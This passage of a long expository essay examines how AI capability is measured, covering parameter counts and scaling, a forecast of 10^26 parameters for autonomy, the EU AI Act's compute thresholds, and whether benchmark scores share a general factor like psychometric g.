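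The scaling laws are therefore good evidence for ranking models within a family of similar models with similar training, but they don't provide a unit of intelligence. It would take a separate study to find out how a 16% fall in loss affects a model's ability to prove theorems or run a business.

### Why the count has become a poor guide

Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and developers now often use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 is about right only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. This leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a tenth of the compute to run. If millions of people are going to use a model, it makes sense to train a small one for much longer than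 the Chinchilla rule recommends. Such a model can beat a larger one that had less training, especially if its developer has also chosen the data more carefully.

Many models also use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total that the computer has to store and the number active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion in total and 32 billion active. Kimi K2 therefore has more total parameters but fewer active ones, and neither count is obviously the right one to compare with an ordinary model's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google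 don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so the public can't compare those models by size at all.

A third way to get more from fewer parameters is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. These outputs give a clearer training signal than ordinary text because they include the probability the large model assigned to each possible answer. The searchless chess transformer learned from Stockfish in much the same way, but its parameter count doesn't reflect this.

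Finally, parameter counts can't reflect improvements that come from doing more computation while answering. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses about as many operations as a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. In Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row experiments, GPT-OSS-120B won more games at a higher reasoning setting with the same parameters.

Training compute is a better measure than parameter count because it also reflects the amount of training data, but it too is becoming unreliable. OpenAI hasn't published the figures, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded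 for good answers.

### How strong is the correlation?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) combined scores on 12 tests into a general factor and compared it with parameter count for 577 publicly listed models. The correlation was 0.54, or 0.62 when they compared only ranks.

With a correlation of about this size, if you pick two of the models at random, the one with more parameters will have the higher general score roughly 70% of the time, assuming both quantities roughly follow bell curves. That's better than chance, but parameter count would be a poor way to choose a model. Ilić and Gignac estimated that it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in general scores.

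Most of the benefit also came among smaller models. General scores rose steeply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and then rose slowly. Scores on a second factor, for knowledge and reading, had essentially no relation to parameter count beyond 45 billion. Only ten of the models had more than 80 billion parameters, so the data provide little evidence about very large ones.

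Ilić and Gignac couldn't control for the amount or quality of training data, because too few developers had published those details. The correlation exaggerates the effect of size if larger models also tended to get better data, but it understates what size could do with enough data if many of them were undertrained, as Gopher was. It describes how useful parameter count was for ranking the models people had built, not what adding parameters would do.

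### A forecast of 10²⁶ parameters

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that general autonomy would require 10²⁶ parameters, a hundred trillion times as many as a trillion-parameter model has.

Their measure, which they first called the Intelligence Test and later the Survival Game, is the number of failed attempts before a system finds the right answer. To test a language model, they take text a person wrote and have the model rank every possible next word. If the word the person used comes fifth, the model has failed four times.

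If the probability of x failures falls as x^−α, the decay rate α measures how quickly larger numbers of failures become rarer. The average number of failures is finite only if α is above 2, and the variance is finite only if α is above 3. Zhan and colleagues call a system Limited if α is below 2, Capable if it is between 2 and 3, and Autonomous if it is above 3. They reason that a system with a finite average and variance can reliably find answers by itself.

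They measured α for Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they plotted α against parameter count on logarithmic scales, the points lay roughly on a straight line. They extended the line until α reached 3, which happened at about 10¹⁸ parameters for structured tasks such as coding, 10²¹ for harder ones such as writing medical papers, and 10²⁶ for general text from the web. Just storing 10²⁶ parameters would take 5 × 10¹⁵ Nvidia H100 chips, worth 40 million times the market value of Apple. If the largest feasible model started at a trillion parameters and doubled in size every 18 months, it would take 70 years to reach 10²⁶.

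These calculations are correct, but the forecast relies almost entirely on extrapolation. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends the trend by a further factor of about 10¹⁵. Suppose the largest model has an α of 1.5 on general text. To reach 3 at 10²⁶ parameters, α must grow as N^0.020. If the true exponent were 0.025, α would reach 3 at about 10²³ parameters, roughly a thousandth as many. Nobody can measure the exponent accurately enough from a few models to tell which forecast is right.

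On several tasks, the largest models had already begun to fall below the line. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the data and training methods were no longer good enough for models of that size, and they assume that future researchers will fix this. They call the assumption optimistic, and in one sense it is, because even more parameters would be needed if models kept falling further below the line. But the assumption treats better training only as a way to stay on the line. If better training, or more computation while answering, can raise α at a fixed size, far fewer parameters could be needed.

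I would worry even more about what counts as a failure, if the

 aim is to measure autonomy. Suppose a person wrote "The weather was dreadful" and the model ranks "awful", "terrible" and "bad" above "dreadful". That is three failures, although all four words are fine. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of attempts needed to find one particular answer is proportional to the number needed to find any good answer, and they say that they haven't yet checked this. On the general task, reaching the Autonomous level means guessing other people's exact words with extraordinary reliability. It isn't clear that any human could do it, and humans manage to be autonomous anyway.

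Oddly, models in the test also did worse on primary-school sums than on competition problems, and Zhan and colleagues conclude that current models can hardly add and subtract. But the models had to give the final number immediately for the sums, while for the competition problems they predicted a written solution one word at a time and could see all the correct words up to that point. The comparison mostly shows how much written working helps, as it did in Xu and colleagues' path-finding puzzles.

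The decay rate, α, is also uncertain. A model's vocabulary is finite, so the true average and variance are always finite, and "infinite" here means "would take too much computation to be practical". Whether they would be finite in the idealised version depends on what happens at very large numbers of failures, but Zhan and colleagues fitted α to counts between 10 and 100 because the data beyond that were too scattered. The figure of 10²⁶ is not a good estimate of what autonomy requires, because it is at most an estimate of how large a Qwen2.5-style model would have to be to predict web text almost perfectly through size alone.

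### Neurons and synapses

To show how large 10²⁶ is, Zhan and colleagues say it is 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains combined. But a parameter is a weight on a connection, so its closest counterpart is a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Using their round figure of 10¹⁰ people, all human brains combined have 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ synapses, which lowers the multiple from 100,000 to between 10 and 100.

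Neuron counts don't rank animals by intelligence very well either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in controlling movement. In the cerebral cortex, which matters more for reasoning, humans have about 16 billion and elephants fewer than 6 billion. But the long-finned pilot whale has an estimated 37 billion in its neocortex, so ranking animals by cortical neurons would put it above humans.

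Brain volume and IQ correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in people, so volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac found a stronger correlation of 0.54 for parameters, but the two figures aren't really comparable because healthy adult brains rarely differ in volume by more than a factor of two, while the language models differed in size by a factor of hundreds. A proxy nearly always looks weaker when it varies less across the things being compared.

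A count of synapses also can't be converted into an equivalent count of parameters. A parameter is one number that normally stays fixed after training, while a synapse's strength can change within milliseconds or over years, depending on recent activity and the chemicals around it. Neurons also do some processing in their branches, before signals reach the cell body. And the brain uses many of its synapses to see, balance and breathe, which no language model has to do. Even if a model had 10¹⁵ parameters, matching the brain's synapse count, we still wouldn't know how intelligent it was.

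### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators need a rule they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and the European Union chose one based on size. Its 2024 AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general enough to qualify.

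In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission replaced this with an indicative criterion based on training compute. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The second condition excludes a network trained with that much compute only to play chess. The criterion is indicative because a model above the compute threshold can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a model below the threshold can still meet it.

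The Act itself sets a higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include its parameter count, benchmark results and number of users.

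Chinchilla's training took about 6 × (70 billion parameters) × (1.4 trillion tokens), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is well above the first threshold but about one-seventeenth of the second.

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, it combines parameters and data in a single number, and it is harder to dispute than a claim about intelligence. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. The Act's preamble describes compute only as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

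The main objection is that the approximation gets worse over time. As training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute, so models below a fixed threshold can be increasingly capable. The law would treat Chinchilla and Gopher the same, although their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points. The threshold also excludes computation used while answering. Risk also depends on who can use the model and for what, so even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't be a measure of risk.

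These are good objections to treating 10²⁵ as the point where models become dangerous, but weaker objections to using it as a filter. A regulator needs only a rough ranking and a way to correct mistakes to decide which models deserve a closer look, and the Act allows for both. It also lets the Commission change the threshold as technology improves. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

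## Do AI benchmark scores share a general factor?

The general score that Ilić and Gignac compared with parameter counts comes from a method psychologists have used on people for more than a century. Charles Spearman's *“General Intelligence,” Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) compared schoolchildren's standing in different subjects with how well they could tell musical pitches apart. Children who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. At one school, the correlations ranged from 0.83, between classics and French, to 0.40, between music and telling pitches apart.

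When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold. Scores in two subjects could instead correlate negatively, for example in a school where students who spent more time on French spent less on mathematics. Spearman attributed the positive manifold to a general factor, which psychologists now call g, and he thought it reflected a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*.

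AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also all positively correlated, and more strongly than people's scores on different tests. But the share of variation that studies attribute to a general factor depends a lot on the method, tests and models they use.

### How to extract a general factor

Here are made-up scores for five models on three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
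| A | 30 | 35 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 45 | 80 |

The tests have different averages and spreads, so the first step is to standardise them, by measuring how far each score is from its test's average in units of that test's spread. The maths scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 steps of 10 marks from their average, and the coding scores are −1, −2, 0, 2 and 1 steps of 5 marks from theirs. To get the correlation, multiply these numbers pair by pair, add up the products, and divide by the total that either test would get if paired with itself. For maths and coding, that is

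(2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2) ÷ (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.8.

| | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| History | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The next step is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. One way to find the weights is to start with the row totals, which are 2.4 for maths, 2.4 for coding and 2.2 for history. Each row is then added up again, with each correlation multiplied by the current weight of the test in that column. The new totals become the next weights, and the process repeats until their proportions stop changing. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the final weights are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54. History has a slightly lower weight because it correlates less strongly with the other two tests.

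Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the three tests have a total variance of 3. The weighted sum, or first component, has a variance of 2.34, which statisticians call its eigenvalue. It therefore accounts for 2.34 ÷ 3, or 78%, of the total variance.

Factor analysis instead assumes that each score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that test, which includes luck. A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor. If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89 for maths, 0.89 for coding and 0.67 for history reproduce the correlations in the table, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8 and 0.89 × 0.67 is about 0.6. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor. This share averages 68% across the three tests.

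So the same scores give 78% by one method and 68% by the other, because a principal component also absorbs some of the variation peculiar to each test. The number of tests matters too. If K tests have an average correlation of r, the first component's share is at least

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

When tests have an average correlation of 0.5, the minimum share of variance that the first principal component explains is 67% for three tests and 54% for twelve. Even for three uncorrelated tests, it would explain at least 33%.

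Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, or generate random scores, so that any correlation between tests is due to chance. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, and keep a component only if it explains more variance than the component of the same rank in nearly all of the random datasets.

### Twelve tests and 591 models

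In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded benchmark scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so the researchers filtered the set down to 591. Two looser filters, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73. The average for people is about 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Half of the AI tests had more than 500 questions, which makes scores more reliable. None tested spatial ability, so they were less varied than a full set of human tests. But the six shortest AI tests still had an average correlation of 0.63, and the average among the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test is only 0.55 to 0.60.

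Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four groups that psychologists use for people: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialised knowledge. The statistical model based on these groups failed, and its estimates included negative variances, which are impossible. It may have failed because the correlations between tests did not match the groups. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, was in the reasoning group, but it correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, from the reading group, and at only 0.45 with a set of mathematical questions from its own group. Oddly, the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, which Ilić and Gignac had put in different groups.

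A single factor didn't fit well either. If one factor produces all the correlations among four tests, you can split the tests into two pairs, multiply the two correlations together, and get the same answer however you choose the pairs, because each answer is the product of all four loadings. But for HellaSwag, Winogrande, the word problems in GSM8K and a test of mathematical knowledge, the three answers are

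0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, 0.58 × 0.73 = 0.42 and 0.61 × 0.69 = 0.42.

HellaSwag and Winogrande share something that the two maths tests lack. The first principal component of these four tests would still account for about 80% of the variation, so a dominant first component doesn't show that a single factor is enough to explain the scores.

The model that fit had a general factor for all 12 tests and a weaker second factor for knowledge and reading. It also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac chose this structure only after simpler ones had failed, so someone should check it on new data, but the general factor itself looks robust because every test had a loading of at least 0.64. The 65.6% isn't directly comparable with the larger figures from studies that use principal components,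 since by the formula above, an average correlation of 0.73 would give a first principal component that accounts for at least 75% of the variation.

They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement. Gignac's definition of intelligence requires success on novel tasks, and a model that has trained on similar questions may only be showing what it has learned. They also thought that a factor should cover spatial as well as verbal tests to be called "general intelligence".

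### Newer models and stranger tests

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar factor in newer data. It applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists had designed for people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns and works out what belongs in the empty corner. In the second test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that can't contain one. The third is a card-sorting game. The test-taker has to learn from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes without warning.

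Models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. This supports a general factor, because the tests are very different from most of the benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same benchmark average. With only ten models, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.97, and the second from about −0.6 to 0.7.

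The models generally had trouble with pictures. In the box-searching test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. People, by contrast, found the written version of the matrices test harder, answering about 44% correctly compared with 81% for the picture version. A set of benchmarks with few visual tasks could therefore miss an important difference between models, which would make its general factor look larger than it should.

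Not every study has found one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues that divided the performance of 29 models into three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and correlated factors can share a general factor, as the broad abilities in human psychology do. The result therefore conflicts less with Ilić and Gignac's single general factor than the *ADELE technical blog* suggests. With only 29 models, the three-factor model also fitted poorly by the usual standards.

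### A second dimension in the scores

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or maths, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. A coding benchmark therefore ranks models in a similar order to a maths benchmark. This is good evidence for a general factor, but it also suggests that maths benchmarks have weak discriminant validity as measures of mathematical ability.

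In late 2025, Epoch AI looked for variation in benchmark scores that the general factor did not explain. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes its principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, limited to models with at least eight scores. Every listed benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, which explained about half of the variation. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were no larger than chance would produce.

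Models scored high on the second component if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The result fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and on models that act for the user, but it is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests, partly because many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which could exaggerate similarities among one company's models.

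The first component accounted for only half of the variation here, far less than other studies report. A likely reason is the variety of the benchmarks, which ranged from competition maths to the factory-building game Factorio. The method doesn't explain the difference, since principal components usually give higher figures than factor analysis. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), by contrast, the first component accounts for 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. That component could simply be skill at cybersecurity, since almost any set of similar tests will produce a large first component.

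*AGC-Bench* (2026) provides another example, from tests of creativity. Its first factor accounts for 81.5% of the variation across six creative domains, and remains when the researchers control for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They take this as a sign that the factor isn't just reasoning ability. But controlling for reasoning doesn't remove everything that a general factor might include, such as knowledge or skill at following instructions.

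The table also includes *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a study of whether the general factor has changed over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, mostly exam questions | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 popular benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Varied benchmarks from 2023 on | Principal components | About 50% |
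| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | First eigenvalue | 81.5% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 cybersecurity tasks | Principal components | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 popular benchmarks | Principal components | 90% |

These figures depend on the range of models as well as on the tests, and the range also affected the correlation with parameter count. Epoch AI warns that old and new models will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. The figures therefore don't show that the general factor is stronger in one set of models than in another, or that AI has a more general intelligence than people, whose general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

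### Is the general factor shrinking?

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the leading models of late 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Scores were available for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. Early models predate many of the benchmarks, and developers have stopped reporting scores on older benchmarks for new models, so most of the analysis uses four or five benchmarks.

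Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Much of that could come from newer models being better at everything, so Krakauer estimated a straight-line trend over time for each test and removed it. The adjusted scores showed how much better or worse each model was than expected for its release date. All ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation.

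This result shows that the positive manifold isn't only a product of progress over time. Model size could still explain the correlations, since small and large models come out in the same month, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for scale. But the correlations themselves are well established, because they appear in several separate collections of scores, under different statistical methods, and among models of similar age.

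Krakauer also claims that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the four tests other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
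| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his interpretation, the peak came when every developer was taking the same approach, with larger networks and more data, and the decline came as they began to specialise, for example by training models to write out long chains of reasoning. This is plausible and fits Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's models have a distinct profile.

The last row contains too few models to support it. With only four models, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Even for the seven models of the previous period, Krakauer's shuffled scores produced a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20. He acknowledges that he can't test the last period statistically.

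He also reports that the second component's eigenvalue rose to 1.88 in this period, well above the common cut-off of 1 for keeping a component. The correct value is 1.41. His formula divides by the number of models when standardising the scores and later by one less than that number, which inflates every eigenvalue by a third when there are four models. In every set of scores large enough for a permutation test, the second component failed it.

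The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, eight in the earlier period and seven in the later one, and Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with all five tests. He argues that the fall can't be an effect of progress over time, because models within a period are only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six, so the earlier models had more time to differ in overall ability. He shows that the first component in each period is larger than chance would produce, but he doesn't show that the difference between the periods is larger than chance would produce.

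Ceiling effects could also produce a fall. When the best models all score around 90% on a test, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with anything else. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.9 across a wide range of models. If a later group of models follows the same trend, with the same scatter around it, but is only a quarter as spread out on one of the tests, the correlation within that group is 0.46. GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval were all close to their ceilings for leading models by the last period, and Krakauer notes that a saturated test is useless for factor analysis.

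His cumulative analysis shows much less change. He starts with the earliest models that have all four scores and adds the others in order of release, recalculating each time. The first component's share of the variance stays above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer says the early models hide the later decline, and they probably would hide a real one. But keeping the early models also keeps the wide range of ability that the separate periods lose, so the cumulative figures are also what one would expect if the factor hadn't changed.

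Krakauer also looked for structure beyond the general factor by subtracting the first component and correlating what was left. The benchmarks formed two clusters, reasoning (MATH and GPQA Diamond, correlated at 0.59) and execution (GSM8K and HumanEval, 0.53). Correlations between the clusters were mostly negative, reaching −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He takes these negative correlations as evidence that models gain some abilities at the expense of others.

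But subtracting a general score produces negative correlations automatically. If you subtract each pupil's average from her marks in two subjects, the two remainders are always equal and opposite, however the subjects are related. With five tests that count about equally, the leftover correlations have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. When he removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47, so models that were unusually good at one for their age tended to be good at the other too. The clusters may be real, because the correlations within them were also the strongest when he removed only the time trend, at 0.86 and 0.90. That would mean some abilities are more closely related than others, as they are in people, but it would not mean that one ability comes at the expense of another.

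The case for a shrinking general factor rests mainly on comparing eight models from one period with seven from another period of a different length, using tests that were about to become too easy for the best models. A better study would give a few dozen models released within the same few months the same wide range of tests, all hard enough that even the best models score well below the maximum. It would then repeat this a year later with models whose abilities vary about as much.

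## Does a general factor show that one underlying ability exists?

A general factor summarizes how test scores vary together. Many people also take it to be an ability inside the test-taker that causes all the scores to be high or low together. Psychologists call the summary psychometric g and the supposed cause psychological g. The positive manifold in AI benchmarks is good evidence for the summary, but inferring the cause requires a further argument. The usual one is that something must be making the scores correlate, and a single shared ability is the simplest candidate.

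A general factor appears whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever produced them. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) generated 1,000 random sets of positive correlations between five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. He also ran a similar analysis on ten attributes of cars. The leading factor rose with price, weight, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy, so it roughly measured how big a car was. This factor is a useful description of the cars, but no single part makes a car big, powerful and expensive.

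### One cause or a thousand small ones

Spearman attributed g to a single cause, which he called "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, a later defender of g, identified this cause as the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others have suggested brain size or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues noted in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none of these is generally accepted as the single source of g. If tests had only one cause in common, they would no longer correlate once statisticians had controlled for it. Spearman's data nearly fit this pattern, but data from larger and more varied sets of tests did not, so his successors added narrower factors alongside g.

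In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor can appear without a common cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent processes, so that strength in one says nothing about strength in another. Each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of those 500 processes. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, and their correlation is the shared part divided by the whole:

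250 ÷ 500 = 0.5.

By the formula in the previous section, the first principal component of five such tests accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5, or 60%, of the variance.

All five tests have about 31 processes in common (1,000 ÷ 2⁵), but these are not the main cause of the correlations. If we remove them, each test still has about 469 processes and shares about 219 with each of the others. The correlations fall only to 0.47, and the first component still accounts for 57% of the variance.

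Shalizi ran a larger version, with 11 tests drawing on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of those abilities contributed to every test, yet one factor described 48% of the variance, and the scores comfortably passed a standard statistical check for a single factor. The 48% was high by chance, since the average over 1,000 repeats was 29%. Shalizi also concedes that real intelligence tests fail the check, so the model passes it too easily.

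Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, takes Spearman's side and argues that Thomson had merely cut general ability into pieces. He is right about the statistics. If two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), the same as a general factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ would produce. In the example, each test correlates at 0.71 with a person's total strength across all 1,000 processes, and 0.71 × 0.71 gives the expected correlation of 0.5 between two tests. That total is a real quantity and people differ in it, but only the separate processes produce the test scores.

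Thomson and Spearman can therefore agree about every correlation and still disagree about what would happen if the underlying causes changed. In Spearman's theory, more mental energy would raise every score, whereas in Thomson's, strengthening one process would slightly raise the scores on about half the tests and not affect the others. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats this as an example of a familiar problem in the philosophy of science, that the same evidence can fit more than one theory.

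Thomson's theory also has problems. Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected, as van der Maas and colleagues report, that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though a narrow test should use few processes. They added that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, while a model of widely shared processes predicts that many abilities would suffer a little. Shalizi uses similar evidence against g, noting that studies of brain damage have revealed many specific links between abilities that factor analysis never predicted. Spearman's theory can explain a specific loss by a factor peculiar to one test, but it doesn't predict which losses will occur.

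### Abilities that help each other grow

Scores can also correlate because abilities develop together. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water might also have more plants and more kinds of fish, and a factor analysis of such lakes would find a general factor of lake quality. An ecologist would explain that factor by how the plants, fish and water affect one another, rather than by a single source of quality.

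In their model, which they call mutualism, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and the other abilities raise that limit. With two abilities, growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + M × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + M × x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the final levels, K₁ and K₂ are the limits each would have reached alone, and M is the strength of the help. Let M be 0.25, and suppose one child's own limit for reading is 10 points higher than another's, with the same limit for memory. She will end up 10.7 points ahead in reading and also 2.7 points ahead in memory. If the limits are independent and vary equally across children, reading and memory will correlate at 0.47. This is about as high as typical correlations between human tests, although nothing caused both abilities.

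Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is a more realistic descendant of Thomson's theory, in which tests sample all processes equally. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, Kovacs and Conway think that tests draw more often on domain-general processes, such as controlling attention, than on processes specific to words or pictures. The domain-general processes also act as bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another in the same domain, but domain-general processes can't compensate for one another. For example, a large vocabulary may make up for a reader's poor grasp of grammar, but not for losing track of the question.

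This comes close to a common cause, but according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the theory holds that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019), which Kovacs and Conway co-wrote, describes g as an index of a network of processes and not a psychological attribute.

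### Prediction, stability and the charge of reification

To reify something is to mistake an abstraction for a thing. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized this charge against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), and Shalizi makes a statistical version of it. Factor analysis will produce a general factor from any set of positive correlations, so producing one is no evidence that it corresponds to anything in the head. Tredoux replies that Thomson's theory reifies on a larger scale, since it replaces one hidden entity with hundreds. That is a reasonable objection to believing that Thomson's processes exist, but it doesn't help Spearman. His inference from correlations to a single cause fails if those processes are even possible.

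Defenders of g have better evidence than the correlations between individual tests alone. Scores on g predict job performance, educational attainment and health, and Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently built sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Neither result would be likely if g were an accident of one choice of tests.

But we should expect both if g is a good summary of many separate causes. A cost-of-living index predicts how much families will spend next month, although the index doesn't make anything expensive. Shalizi suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks might predict success in life even better than IQ does, though that combination is clearly not a single trait.

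Finding a similar general factor in different sets of tests doesn't show that one underlying ability exists either. If people take two sets of 20 Thomson tests, with no test in common, their totals on the two sets will correlate at 0.95, because each total is a good estimate of strength across the whole pool of processes. Real sets of tests may also agree partly because psychologists are more likely to accept a new intelligence test if it correlates with the old ones.

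### Why AI scores would correlate anyway

The rival explanations for why people's test scores correlate are partly guesswork. But there are several known reasons for AI models' scores to correlate, and none requires a general ability inside the model.

One possible explanation for the positive correlations is that later models are better at nearly everything. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations stayed positive when Krakauer removed the time trend.

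Krakauer also points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. This text mixes history, computer code and arithmetic, so a developer who collects more of it, or filters it better, will improve a model's scores in all three subjects at once. Overlap alone wouldn't produce a general factor, since text that every model had learned equally well couldn't explain any difference between them.

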